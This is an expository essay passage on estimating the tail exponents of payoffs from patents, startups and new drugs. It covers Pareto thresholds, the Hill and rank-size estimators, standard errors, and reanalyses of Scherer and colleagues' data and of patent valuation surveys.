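# How heavy are the tails of innovation payoffs? Estimates from patents, startups and drugs, and whether they apply to AI safety research

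## What a tail exponent measures, and why one and two are thresholds

A small number of inventions, startups and drugs earn most of their group's total earnings. Economists usually summarise this inequality in one number, the tail exponent, which measures how quickly payoffs become rare as they get larger. A low exponent means that they become rare slowly, which statisticians call a heavy tail. Several estimates of the exponent for patents, startup investments and new drugs are near or below one. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) lists the returns from some technological innovations among the quantities with an exponent below one, along with losses from nuclear accidents and cyber attacks.

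One is a threshold because a power law with an exponent of one or less has no finite average. The average payoff would never settle, however many projects were included. Whether real inventions behave like this, and whether the answer has any bearing on work that nobody sells, such as AI safety research, depends on what the exponent measures and how people estimate it.

### The Pareto distribution and its two thresholds

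The exponent belongs to a distribution named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. As *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) recounts, Pareto studied wealth in the form of land, and plotted the fraction of people whose wealth exceeded a given level against that level. The fraction fell as a fixed power of the level. For a payoff X and any value x above a minimum m,

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

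where α (alpha) is the tail exponent. "Power law" is the more general name for this pattern. At α = 1, payoffs above ten million dollars are ten times rarer than payoffs above one million. At 0.7 they are only five times rarer, at 1.3 twenty times, and at 2 a hundred times. The same ratios hold between a hundred million and ten million, and so on upward, so the distribution has no typical size. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts this with human height: the tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

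In real data, usually only the large values follow the formula, so anyone who fits it has to choose a cut-off above which observations count as the tail.

The St. Petersburg lottery shows why a tail exponent of one is a threshold. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. The chance of this is 2^(−n), so each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected payoff (a 1/2 chance of two dollars, a 1/4 chance of four, and so on). There are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected payoff is infinite. This is called a paradox because, as Chen and Wang remark, few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play. Doubling the prize halves the chance of winning at least that much, so the tail exponent is one.

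A Pareto distribution works the same way at other rates. Suppose we sort the payoffs into bands that double in size, from the minimum m to 2m, from 2m to 4m, and so on. Each band holds 2^(−α) times as many payoffs as the band below it, and they are twice as large, so it adds 2^(1−α) times as much to the mean. At α = 1.3 that factor is 0.81, so the additions shrink and the mean is αm/(α − 1), or 4.3 times the minimum. At α = 1 every band adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. At α = 0.7 each band adds 23% more than the one before it, so the sum grows even faster.

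The variance depends on squared payoffs, which quadruple from one band to the next, so each band contributes 2^(2−α) times as much as the one before. The variance is finite only if that factor is below one, which requires α to be above two. Chen and Wang note that, in general, the nth moment (the average of the nth power of X) is infinite exactly when α is n or less.

When the exponent is between one and two, the mean exists but the variance does not. An average of observations still converges, but slowly. The largest of n draws should lie near the level that one draw in n exceeds, and setting (m/x)^α equal to 1/n puts that level at m·n^(1/α). Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, reports a theorem by Bingham and Teugels that, for exponents in this range, the gap between the sum of the draws and its expected value stays of the same order as the largest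 draw, however many draws there are. Dividing that gap by n gives the error in the average, which therefore shrinks as n^(1/α − 1). With a finite variance, halving the error takes four times as many observations. At α = 1.3, it takes about twenty times as many.

For exponents above one there is also a simple formula for concentration. The best fraction p of payoffs begins at the level m·p^(−1/α). Above any level, Pareto payoffs again follow a Pareto distribution with the same exponent, so the mean of this top group exceeds the overall mean by the factor p^(−1/α). Multiplying by p, the group's share of the number of projects, gives its share of the total payoff:

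share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)

At α = 1.3, the top tenth holds 0.1^0.231, or about 59%, of the total, and the top hundredth holds about 35%. The 80-20 rule, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth, holds only at an exponent of about 1.16.

| Tail exponent | How much rarer a payoff ten times larger is | Mean | Variance | Share of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
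| 0.7 | 5 times | infinite | infinite | approaches 100% as the sample grows |
| 1.0 | 10 times | infinite | infinite | approaches 100%, more slowly |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 4.3m | infinite | 59% |
| 2.0 | 100 times | 2m | infinite | 32% |
| 3.0 | 1,000 times | 1.5m | finite | 22% |

### Below one, and what "infinite mean" claims

At an exponent of one or less the share formula no longer applies, because there is no finite mean to divide by. What happens instead depends on how many draws there are. Take α = 0.7. The largest of 10 draws is typically around 27 times the minimum, and the largest of 1,000 draws around 19,000 times. Clusel and Bertin (2008), in *Global fluctuations in physical systems*, show that for exponents below one the sum of the draws grows at the same rate as the largest draw, as n^(1/α). Divide by n, and the typical average grows as n^(1/α − 1). Going from 10 draws to 1,000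 therefore raises it about sevenfold, and going from 1,000 to 100,000 raises it about sevenfold again. ("Typical" here means something like the median, since the expected value of the average is infinite from the first draw on.)

Nguyen cites another result of Bingham and Teugels, that for exponents below one the sum divided by the largest draw tends on average to 1/(1 − α). At an exponent of 0.7 that is 3.3, so the largest project would hold something like a third of the total value, whether there were a thousand projects or a million. This matters to anyone deciding how widely to spread money. When the mean is finite, the largest draw's share tends to zero as the number of draws grows, but at an exponent of 1.3 it falls by only about two-fifths with each tenfold increase in draws.

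A distribution with an infinite mean can still describe real data, even though every real sample has a finite average. Newman considers what would happen if many people each drew a sample from such a distribution and averaged it. Most would get moderate figures and a few would get enormous ones, so no single average would be a reliable guide to the next. Chen and Wang, following the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, argue that a finite sample average cannot rule out an infinite-mean model, because the test is whether the average stabilises as the sample grows. They also point out that such distributions arise from ordinary operations. For example, dividing one by a random number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 gives a Pareto distribution with an exponent of exactly one, which has an infinite mean.

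So anyone who says a payoff has an infinite mean is assuming that its tail keeps falling at the same slow rate beyond the largest observation, without end. Data can make this assumption more or less plausible, but they do not settle it. Klar (2024), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, notes that determining whether a mean is finite "faces fundamental difficulties", although some statisticians have tried to build tests for it.

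### Two conventions for one number

Published exponents come in two versions that differ by one, and readers who mix them up will get the thresholds wrong. The formula above gives the chance of exceeding x. Many authors, especially physicists, start instead from the probability density, the relative frequency of payoffs near x. For the Pareto distribution the density is αm^α / x^(α+1), so its power, the density exponent, is one larger than the tail exponent. Newman writes α for the density exponent, as does *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), the standard reference on fitting power laws. Chen and Wang and Klar write α for the tail exponent.

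A density exponent is one higher than the corresponding tail exponent, so its thresholds are two for a finite mean and three for a finite variance. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) states the thresholds this way and gives 2.16 as the density exponent behind the 80-20 rule, equivalent to a tail exponent of 1.16. Newman reports a density exponent of 2.30 for the populations of American cities. The tail exponent is therefore 1.3, which makes the variance infinite, and Newman calculates that the largest tenth of cities should hold about 60% of the people. Mistaking 2.30 for the tail exponent would suggest a finite variance and a fairly mild tail. The same mistake is worse for wars, where Newman's density exponent is 1.80, because it would suggest a finite mean when the tail exponent is 0.80 and the mean is infinite.

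Extreme-value statisticians use a third convention, the reciprocal 1/α, in which a higher number means a heavier tail. The quickest way to tell which convention an author uses is to find the value at which they say the mean stops being finite.

### Two ways to estimate the exponent

Suppose six projects paid back 30, 14, 9, 6, 4 and 2 million dollars. These invented numbers are far too few for a real estimate, but they are enough to show both common methods.

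The older method, the rank-size regression, ranks the payoffs from the largest (rank 1) to the smallest (rank 6) and uses ordinary least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithm of rank against the logarithm of payoff. This works because a payoff's rank divided by the sample size is the fraction of payoffs at least that large, and the Pareto formula for that fraction is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic scales. For the six payoffs, the slope is −0.68, so the estimate of α is 0.68.

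That estimate is biased, however. *Rank-1/2* (Gabaix and Ibragimov, 2009) proves that the method's estimates are too low on average in small samples, and that subtracting one half from every rank before taking logarithms removes most of the bias. On the six payoffs, the correction raises the estimate from 0.68 to 0.89. The paper also shows that the standard error printed by regression software is far too small, because ranked observations are not independent. The correct standard error is about √(2/n) times the estimate, where n is the number of tail observations. In simulations with 50 tail observations and a true exponent of 1, the uncorrected method gave an average estimate of 0.924 and an average printed standard error of 0.024. Those two figures would look like firm evidence of an exponent below one, but the actual standard deviation of the estimates was 0.185. The corrected method gave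 an average estimate of 1.011 with a standard error of 0.202.

The Hill estimator needs no regression. On the same six payoffs it runs as follows.

1. Choose the cut-off. Here it is the smallest payoff, 2 million, which leaves five above it.
2. Divide each of the five by the cut-off: 15, 7, 4.5, 3 and 2.
3. Take natural logarithms: 2.71, 1.95, 1.50, 1.10 and 0.69.
4. Average them, which gives 1.59, and take the reciprocal. The estimate is 0.63.

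This works because the logarithm of the ratio of a Pareto payoff to the minimum payoff has an average of exactly 1/α. The standard error is about the estimate divided by the square root of the number of payoffs above the cut-off, here 0.63/√5, or 0.28. An exponent of one is only about 1.3 standard errors above the estimate, so the estimate does not rule it out.

If the cut-off is raised to 6 million, three payoffs remain above it and the same steps give 1.05. The projects are the same, but the estimate has moved from below one, where the mean is infinite, to above one, where it is finite. Estimates from real data can also change with the cut-off. Klar used a new method of plotting the tail to examine 40 losses from wind storms, a textbook data set on which earlier formal tests had found no evidence against a Pareto distribution. All 40 losses together corresponded to an exponent of 0.79,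 the 15 largest to 1.26, and the 10 largest to 2.89. Klar concluded that the losses do not follow a Pareto distribution.

Clauset and colleagues explain that a cut-off set too low biases the estimate by including observations that do not follow the power law, while one set too high discards good data and makes the estimate less precise. They found that setting it too low does more damage. They recommend choosing the cut-off for which the data above it lie closest to the fitted power law. In a deliberately hard test, this method needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to work well. When the cut-off is already known, they suggest using at least 50 observations to estimate the exponent. A common informal alternative is to plot the Hill estimate against the cut-off and look for a stretch where it stays level, but sometimes there is none.

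Statisticians disagree about which estimator to prefer. Clauset and colleagues advise against fitting straight lines to logarithmic plots, but their own trial suggests that the objection applies mostly to histograms. From 10,000 artificial draws with a density exponent of 2.5, lines fitted to histograms gave 1.39 and 1.19, while the line fitted to ranks gave 2.487. (The printed error on that last figure was 0.0003, more than forty times smaller than the actual error, which is the fault that Gabaix and Ibragimov describe.) Santos and Cajueiro (2024), in *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents*, defend the regression for a different reason. The Hill estimator is more precise if the data are exactly Pareto above the cut-off, but it is equivalent to a rank-size regression that puts most of the weight on the smallest observations, which are the most likely to be in the tail by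 mistake. In a sample of 10,000, the lowest fifth carries about 90% of the weight. Santos and Cajueiro recommend computing both estimates, which seems right. Where a study reports only one, it helps to know which way that one is likely to err.

The sample mean cannot be used to estimate the exponent reliably when the exponent is near or below one. Munasinghe, Kossinna and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast Tail Index Estimation for Power Law Distributions in R* that an estimator which matches the sample mean to the theoretical mean tends to one whenever the true exponent is one or less, so it cannot give a lower estimate, however heavy the tail.

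### The lognormal, the cap and the four regimes

Both estimators return an exponent whether or not the data follow a power law. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the payoff follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The lognormal's mean, e^(μ + σ²/2), is finite for every σ, as are its variance and all higher moments. Yet with σ = 2, the top tenth of a lognormal holds about 76% of the total, compared with 59% for a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.3, whose variance is infinite. High concentration in a sample is therefore not by itself evidence that the mean is infinite.

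*Effects of network topology on wealth distributions* (2007) describes a Pareto density as a straight line on logarithmic axes and a lognormal density as a parabola. The parabola gets steeper further into the tail, so an exponent fitted to lognormal data rises with the cut-off. This curvature is hard to see in small samples. When Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three plots looked roughly straight.

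A power law can also have an upper limit. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) considers payoffs or losses with a cap far above anything yet observed. For example, a war cannot kill more people than are alive, and a company's sales cannot exceed the economy's output. Below the cap, the data look like an ordinary power law, and the estimated exponent may well be under one. The mean is still finite, as it must be for anything with an upper limit. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same reasoning to pandemics, with the world's population as the limit.

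A mean that is finite only because payoffs are capped may not be very useful, because it depends heavily on the cap. If a power law with an exponent of 0.7 stops at a million times the minimum, its mean is about 145 times the minimum. If it stops at a billion times the minimum, its mean is about 1,170 times the minimum. The cap has to come from knowledge of the subject, because a sample that ends far below the cap gives almost no information about where the cap is.

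That leaves four regimes into which a set of payoffs might fall:

1. a power law with an exponent of one or less, which has no finite mean;
2. a power law with an exponent above one and up to two, which has a mean but no finite variance;
3. a distribution that is very unequal but has all its moments finite, such as the lognormal;
4. a power law with a cap, whose mean is finite and, at low exponents, depends mainly on the cap.

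A power law with an exponent above two fits none of these exactly, because some of its higher moments are infinite. But its mean and variance are finite, so it can be grouped with the third for questions about averages.

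## The first comparison across patents, startups and drugs

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, fitted the same regression to eight sets of payoffs from inventions and new companies, seven of them new to the economics literature, and reported the slopes in one table. The estimated tail exponent is below one in ten of the table's twelve rows. Researchers still rely on this result. For example, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, cite it as a case of data with an infinite mean. But the table has no standard errors, and adding them shows that most of the rows are compatible with an exponent above or below one.

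### Eight sets of payoffs

Two sets of payoffs come from a survey of German patents filed in 1977 and renewed for the full term, in which owners valued their patented inventions. One set covers inventions from Germany and the other covers inventions from the US. Two more sets are royalties from licensed patents, one earned by Harvard University on 118 bundles of patents between 1977 and 1995, and the other by six US research universities in each year from 1991 to 1994. Another two are the gains and losses on 1,053 investments by US venture capital firms. The seventh is the value, at the end of 1995, of $1,000 invested in each of 110 technology companies that had gone public between 1983 and 1986. The last is the estimated profits on 164 new drugs, discounted to the year of launch.

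| Data set | Observations | Share of value in the top tenth | Slope, all observations | Slope, right tail | Observations in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.87 | 81 |
| US-origin patents | 222 | 81–85% | 0.32 | 0.43 | 63 |
| Harvard royalties | 118 | 84% | 0.41 | 0.71 | 30 |
| Six universities, 1991 | 350 | 93% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 153 |
| Six universities, 1992 | 408 | 92% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 186 |
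| Six universities, 1993 | 466 | 91.5% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 214 |
| Six universities, 1994 | 411 | 92% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 233 |
| Startups (Venture Economics) | 383 | 62% | 0.60 | 0.97 | 136 |
| Startups (Horsley-Keogh) | 670 | 59% | 0.77 | 0.90 | 285 |
| Companies gone public | 110 | 62% | 0.44 | 0.82 | 13 |
| Drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 0.43 | 1.22 | 23 |
| Drugs of the 1980s | 66 | 48% | 0.41 | 1.36 | 17 |

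The top tenth's share tends to be higher where the tail slope is lower (their correlation across the twelve rows is −0.83). But the slope depends only on how fast payoffs thin out at the top, while the share also depends on how little the rest earn. The German patents and the Horsley-Keogh startups have nearly the same slope, yet the top tenth holds 88% of the value among the patents and 59% among the startups. For some datasets, Scherer and colleagues had only the number of cases in each range of values, so they estimated the share by assuming a lognormal distribution. In those rows, the share and the slope therefore rest on different assumptions about the shape of the data.

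All the data sets leave out earlier failures, such as patents that lapsed, inventions that nobody licensed and drugs that never reached the market. Including them would raise the top tenth's share but would not change a true tail exponent. If only a fraction q of projects gets far enough to earn anything, the chance of a payoff above x becomes q(m/x)^α, which still falls with the same power of x.

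### How the study fitted the tails

Scherer and colleagues used the rank-size regression, without the later correction that subtracts one half from each rank. They fitted the slope and intercept of the line, first to all observations and then to a right tail that was supposed to be the most valuable quarter of them.

In practice, the tails covered very different shares of the samples. Where the data were grouped into classes, Scherer and colleagues extended the tail down to the first class boundary that took in at least a quarter of the cases, which sometimes included far too many. The tail holds 36% of the Venture Economics startups, 43% of the Horsley-Keogh startups and between 44% and 57% of the university royalties. The German tail holds only about 10% of the sample, because it is limited to patents whose owners had given detailed interviews. For the companies that had gone public, the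 tail is the top 13 of 53 survivors.

These differences matter because the data do not follow a power law throughout. If they did, any cut-off would give about the same slope. In every row the tail slope is higher than the slope over all observations. It is about a sixth higher for the Horsley-Keogh startups and more than three times as high for the drugs of the 1980s. Scherer and colleagues report that the plot bent downward wherever they had individual values, although many of the tails alone were close to straight. (A few plots also had a single value far out to the right, including one German patent worth about a billion marks.) They concluded that a lognormal distribution fitted best in most cases. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, studied the German and US-origin patents separately and also found that a lognormal fitted better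 than a Pareto distribution.

A higher cut-off gives a higher slope on such a plot, so some of the differences between rows may come from the cut-offs. The German figure of 0.87 describes roughly the top tenth, and a slope fitted to the top quarter would probably have fallen between 0.42 and 0.87. That would bring it closer to the 0.43 for US-origin patents, which comes from the top 28%. The slope for university royalties is probably too low, because it was fitted to the top half of the sample.

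Simulations by Gabaix and Ibragimov show how large this error can be. They drew 2,000 values at a time from Student t distributions, whose plots bend before they settle into a power law, and applied their corrected regression. When the true exponent was 2, the average estimate was 1.98 from the 50 largest values but 1.55 from the 500 largest, a quarter of the sample. When the true exponent was 4, the average estimates were 3.44 and 2.05. The standard errors for the top quarter were only 0.10 and 0.13, too small to indicate errors of this size.

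Scherer and colleagues offer one reason why a power law might still produce a bent plot. Patents can add to each other's value or replace each other. To simulate this, they drew 200 values from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.5, put them in random order, and let each one gain or lose a random fraction of its two neighbours' values. The plots bent distinctly, but they hardly bent at all when only gains were allowed. Interactions of this kind could therefore produce the bend, but the simulation is not evidence that real patents affect each other so strongly, and it has no obvious application to startups.

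The date of measurement also matters. Among the companies that had gone public, the slope for the top 13 was 1.25 in 1987. Four years later it had fallen to 0.95, and by 1995 it was down to 0.72. Random growth in share prices can produce such a decline. The table gives 0.82 for 1995, and the paper does not explain the difference. Exponents estimated from one year of royalties and from eighteen years of royalties are therefore not strictly comparable, even if both come from university licences.

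### The missing standard errors

Gabaix and Ibragimov's formula, α√(2/n), gives the missing standard errors. For the German patents, α is 0.87 and n is 81, so the standard error is 0.87 × √(2/81) = 0.137. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 0.60 to 1.14. The same calculation for the other rows gives the following.

| Data set | Slope, right tail | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
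|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.60–1.14 |
| US-origin patents | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.28–0.58 |
| Harvard royalties | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.35–1.07 |
| Six universities, 1991 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.50–0.78 |
| Six universities, 1992 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.52–0.78 |
| Six universities, 1993 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.49–0.73 |
| Six universities, 1994 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.53–0.77 |
| Startups (Venture Economics) | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.74–1.20 |
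| Startups (Horsley-Keogh) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.75–1.05 |
| Companies gone public | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.19–1.45 |
| Drugs of the 1970s | 1.22 | 0.36 | 0.51–1.93 |
| Drugs of the 1980s | 1.36 | 0.47 | 0.45–2.27 |

Only the US-origin patents and the six universities' royalties have estimates clearly below one. Combining the two sets of startups, weighted by precision, gives 0.92 with a range of 0.80 to 1.04, even assuming that no investment appears in both. The combined estimate for drugs is 1.27 with a standard error of 0.29. This is not clearly above one, so the table does not show that drug profits have a finite mean. Nor does it show that their tail is lighter than that of German patents, since the gap of 0.40 between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.32.

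The estimates are probably also a little too low. Gabaix and Ibragimov derive that the uncorrected regression underestimates the exponent, on average, by (ln n)²/(4n) of its true value. This shortfall is 6% for the German patents and 10% for the Harvard royalties, so correcting for it would raise their exponents to about 0.93 and 0.79. The exponent for the Venture Economics startups would rise from 0.97 to just above one.

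A more precise method, such as the Hill estimator, would have narrowed the ranges somewhat. Santos and Cajueiro explain that the variance of the estimate's reciprocal is proportional to 2/n when the regression also estimates the height of the line, 1.25/n when the height is fixed in advance, and 1/n for the Hill estimator. If the Hill estimator had also given 0.87 for the German patents, the range would have been 0.68 to 1.06, which still includes one.

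A different estimator might well have given a different result. Bottazzi, Pirino and Tamagni (2014), in *Zipf Law and the Firm Size Distribution*, compared the usual estimators on simulated company sizes and called the regressions "unreliable and basically useless for appropriate inference". They recommend the Hill estimator whenever individual observations are available, a harsher verdict than Santos and Cajueiro's advice to use both. In earlier work they survey, the corrected regression gave an exponent of 0.87 for the 500 most valuable listed US companies, averaged over 1978 to 2004, while the Hill estimator gave 1.10. The mean is finite only if the exponent is above 1, so the choice of estimator determined whether the estimated distribution had a finite mean.

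Scherer and colleagues argued that with exponents below one, ever-larger portfolios are a doubtful way to reduce risk, because the average return does not converge. A companion paper on the same eight sets, *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000), advised governments to support many projects and not to count numerous failures against a programme, but warned that even a large portfolio would leave substantial variability. The uncertainty about the exponent matters less for this advice, which does not require an infinite mean. At an exponent of 1.3 the average does converge, but so slowly that a portfolio of ordinary size would still be very risky.

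Other conclusions depend on the tail exponent. Chen and colleagues prove that if independent payoffs follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of one or less, spreading the same money more evenly raises the chance of exceeding any given total, so even an investor who enjoys risk should diversify. They also prove that no such result can hold for independent payoffs from the same distribution if its mean is finite. To apply the theorem to the startups or the German patents, we would need to know whether the exponent is above one.

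### How far the standard errors can be trusted

The formula for the standard error assumes independent draws, an exact Pareto distribution above the cut-off, individual values and a reasonably large tail. The tails for the companies gone public and the drugs are too small, so their three ranges are rough indications at best. In Gabaix and Ibragimov's derivation, the leftover error is of order (ln n)²/n. For 13 observations that is about 0.5, which is larger than √(2/n) itself, at 0.39.

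Independence is doubtful for the universities. The four rows come from the same six institutions in consecutive years, and many of the same licences presumably paid every year, so the rows amount to one piece of evidence. Payoffs within a year may also be related, for instance if several licences depend on one discovery. Gabaix and Ibragimov tested their formula on series in which each value carried over half of the previous one. With 200 observations in the tail, the formula gave a standard error of 0.11 when the true spread was 0.20. But even if the standard error for 1991 were twice as large, the range would end at 0.93, which is still too low for a finite mean.

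Grouping data into classes is another source of error, and it affects the rows that look most secure. The US-origin patents were grouped this way, and judging by their oversized tails, the university royalties apparently were too. Bottazzi and colleagues point out that a regression on grouped data is noisier because it has only as many points as there are classes. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) attributes the loss of precision to merging distinct observations, and finds that coarser classes require larger samples.

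A simple case suggests the loss is tolerable. Suppose we know only how many of the 153 royalties in the 1991 tail exceed one higher boundary. If a tenth of them do, we can estimate the exponent from the ratio of the two counts, with a standard error of about 11% of the estimate, the same as the formula gives for individual values. If only three do, the standard error is about 15%. In both cases, the exponent's range stays below one.

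The remaining assumption, an exact power law, is the weakest of the four because the plots bend. A larger sample would not fix this. Santos and Cajueiro simulated data that followed a Pareto distribution only above a threshold, and when they set the cut-off too low, every estimator they tried remained biased as the sample grew. For the university royalties, the exponent far out in the tail would have to be about 55 to 65% higher than the fitted slope to reach one. A gap of that size is quite possible, since the true exponent in the Student t simulations was between 29% and 95% higher than the top-quarter estimate. For the US-origin patents, the exponent would have to be more than twice the fitted slope. These patents are the strongest case in the table for an exponent below one, but the sample is only 63 inventions, whose owners reported their value.

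## Patents: owners' valuations, royalties, citations and stock-market reactions

Nobody records what a patent is worth, so researchers estimate it indirectly. They ask owners or inventors, add up royalties, look at which patents owners pay to renew, count citations by later patents, or measure how a company's share price moves when it receives a patent. The resulting tail exponents range from about 0.4 to 5, mostly because the methods measure different things.

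### Asking owners and inventors

*Revisiting the Private Value of Scientific Inventions* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024) traces surveys of patent value to work by Sanders, Rossman and Harris in 1958. The German survey asked owners for the smallest sum they would have accepted from an independent buyer for the patent in 1980, had they known then what they now knew about the invention's profits. *Private and social functions of patents* (Gambardella, 2023) explains that an owner who sold would have had to pay the buyer to keep using the invention. The answers therefore cover the profits from the invention as well as the extra profits from keeping competitors out.

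Only patents renewed to the end of their term qualified, and renewing a patent that long cost a total of 16,075 marks in fees. Owners placed each patent in a value class, the lowest starting at 40,000 marks and the highest at 50 million. According to Gambardella, the five patents in the highest class held 54% of the total value of the 772 German patents.

Any average calculated from these answers depends heavily on the value assigned to those five patents, as happens when the exponent is near or below one. Gambardella gets an average of 4.4 million marks by using the midpoint of each class and 75 million for the open-ended class. At 75 million each, the five patents would account for only 11% of the total. To account for 54%, with the other classes unchanged, they would have to be worth about 700 million marks each, which would nearly double the average to 8.5 million. One owner did value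 a patent at about a billion marks.

A later survey, PatVal-EU, put a similar question to inventors instead of owners. Its sample was 9,550 European patents first filed between 1993 and 1997 (Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen, 2011, *The Determinants of the Private Value of Patented Inventions*). The survey asked for the lowest price the owner should have demanded from a competitor on the day of the grant, given everything known about the patent by the time of the survey. Inventors chose from ten classes, from under 30,000 euros to over 300 million. *The value of European patents* (Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen, 2008) used the answers to estimate a mean of more than 3 million euros, a median of about a tenth of that, and a most common value of only a few thousand euros.

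That mean is calculated from a lognormal distribution fitted to the answers rather than by averaging them, so it is finite by assumption.

A follow-up survey, InnoS&T, covered patent applications from 2003 to 2005. Several patents often protect one invention, so the survey asked inventors how many patents were technically connected to theirs and what the whole set was worth. Nearly 60% of the patents had no connected patents.

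Gambardella gives the mean and median for both surveys. If values are lognormal, these determine σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of value, because σ² is twice the logarithm of the ratio of mean to median. From σ we can calculate what the Hill estimator would give on a very large sample from the same distribution. For single patents, σ is 2.03. The top tenth starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean logarithm and averages 1.75 above it. Multiplying the difference, 0.47, by σ gives 0.96, and the Hill estimate is the reciprocal, 1.04. The table gives the same calculation for the other measures and cut-offs.

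| Value measured | Mean (million euros) | Median (million euros) | σ | Share of the top tenth | Exponent, top quarter | Exponent, top tenth | Exponent, top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single patent (PatVal-EU) | 3.1 | 0.40 | 2.03 | 77% | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.45 |
| Average patent in a linked set (InnoS&T) | 4.6 | 0.34 | 2.28 | 84% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.29 |
| Whole linked set (InnoS&T) | 10.5 | 0.59 | 2.40 | 87% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.23 |

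In every row, the exponent is below one for the top quarter and above one for the top hundredth. The rise follows from the lognormal assumption, which may not hold for the most valuable patents. Still, a lognormal of this width would produce an exponent close to the German estimate of 0.87 for roughly the top tenth of patents, even though a lognormal has a finite mean.

Survey answers are also opinions, and Gambardella and colleagues worry that enthusiastic inventors overrate their patents, although in a subsample the managers who had developed the inventions gave similar values. Gambardella expects all the surveys to overstate the mean and median, partly because important patents are overrepresented in them. Exaggerating every value by the same factor would not change the exponent. Moderate random errors would not change it either if the true distribution is a power law. If the distribution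 is lognormal, random errors add to σ and make the tail look heavier. For example, if errors made up a quarter of σ² for single patents, the true exponent for the top tenth would be 1.20, not 1.04.

### Royalties and renewal fees

Royalties are sums that licensees paid, so they do not depend on anyone's opinion. Harvard's royalties gave an exponent of 0.71, and royalties at the six other universities gave 0.61 to 0.65. A university receives only part of the profit from a licensed patent, but royalties and profits have the same exponent if that part is the same percentage for every licence.

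If universities accept a lower percentage on the most lucrative inventions, profits have a heavier tail than royalties. If royalties grow as profits to the power b, the tail exponent for profits is b times the exponent for royalties. For example, if b is 0.8, a royalty exponent of 0.65 implies a profit exponent of 0.52.

Renewal records cover far more patents, but they are informative mostly about low-value ones. An owner who stops paying the annual fee shows that they valued further protection at less than the fee. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reproduces the economist Ariel Pakes's 1986 estimates from renewal data. The least valuable half of patents held about 2% of the total value in France, 3% in the UK and 7% in Germany, while the top tenth held 69%, 56% and 47%, respectively.

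The estimates for the top tenth rest on weaker evidence. An owner will pay the last renewal fee whether the patent is worth a hundred thousand marks or a billion. German owners paid 16,075 marks over the full term, less than half the lower limit of the survey's lowest class, so renewal records alone could not distinguish between the 772 patents by value. Arora and colleagues note that researchers have to assume a shape for the distribution to get values for such patents.

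Estimates of how concentrated patent value is can depend heavily on the method. In Pakes's renewal estimates, the top tenth of German patents held 47% of the value, while in the survey it held 88%. Leaving lapsed patents out of the survey should have lowered the top tenth's share, so that omission does not explain the gap. Part of the gap may arise because the patents came from different years and because renewal studies value only the legal protection, not the invention itself. Whatever the cause, renewals do not provide an independent estimate of the tail exponent.

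### Why money values and citations give such different exponents

*The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2004; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2007) estimated exponents for both money values and citations. The money values came from surveys in the Netherlands and the UK and from Harvard's royalties. The citation counts came from two large sets of European and US patents and a small set on CT scanners.

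For the citations and royalties, they used the Hill estimator and chose the cut-off from the data instead of taking a fixed share such as the top quarter. The Dutch and British surveys recorded values only in classes, so for these they used maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the observed number of patents in each class most probable. The calculation is simple when there is only one class boundary above the cut-off. Suppose 100 patents are worth more than a million euros, and 20 of those more than ten million. Patents then become five times rarer when value rises tenfold, so the exponent is log 5 / log 10, or 0.70.

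This calculation uses the number of patents in the top class but not their value, so it doesn't require guessing what the few most valuable patents are worth, as calculating an average would. However, it provides no evidence about how the tail continues above the last boundary.

Silverberg and Verspagen found tail exponents of around 0.7 for monetary values and 3 to 5 for citations. They concluded that the variance of returns, and possibly the mean, may not exist. Their exponent for monetary values is close to the 0.71 that Scherer's group obtained by regression for Harvard's patents. If the Hill estimator gave 0.71 on the same 30 bundles of patents, the 95% range would be 0.46 to 0.96, which excludes 1, unlike the regression's wider range.

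Their conclusion that the tail follows a power law conflicts with that of Harhoff and colleagues, who preferred a lognormal. Sanditov (2005), in *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories*, attributes the disagreement to the cut-off above which a patent counts as part of the tail. Harhoff and colleagues set it at 23,000 marks, little more than the total renewal fee, so they were fitting nearly the whole distribution.

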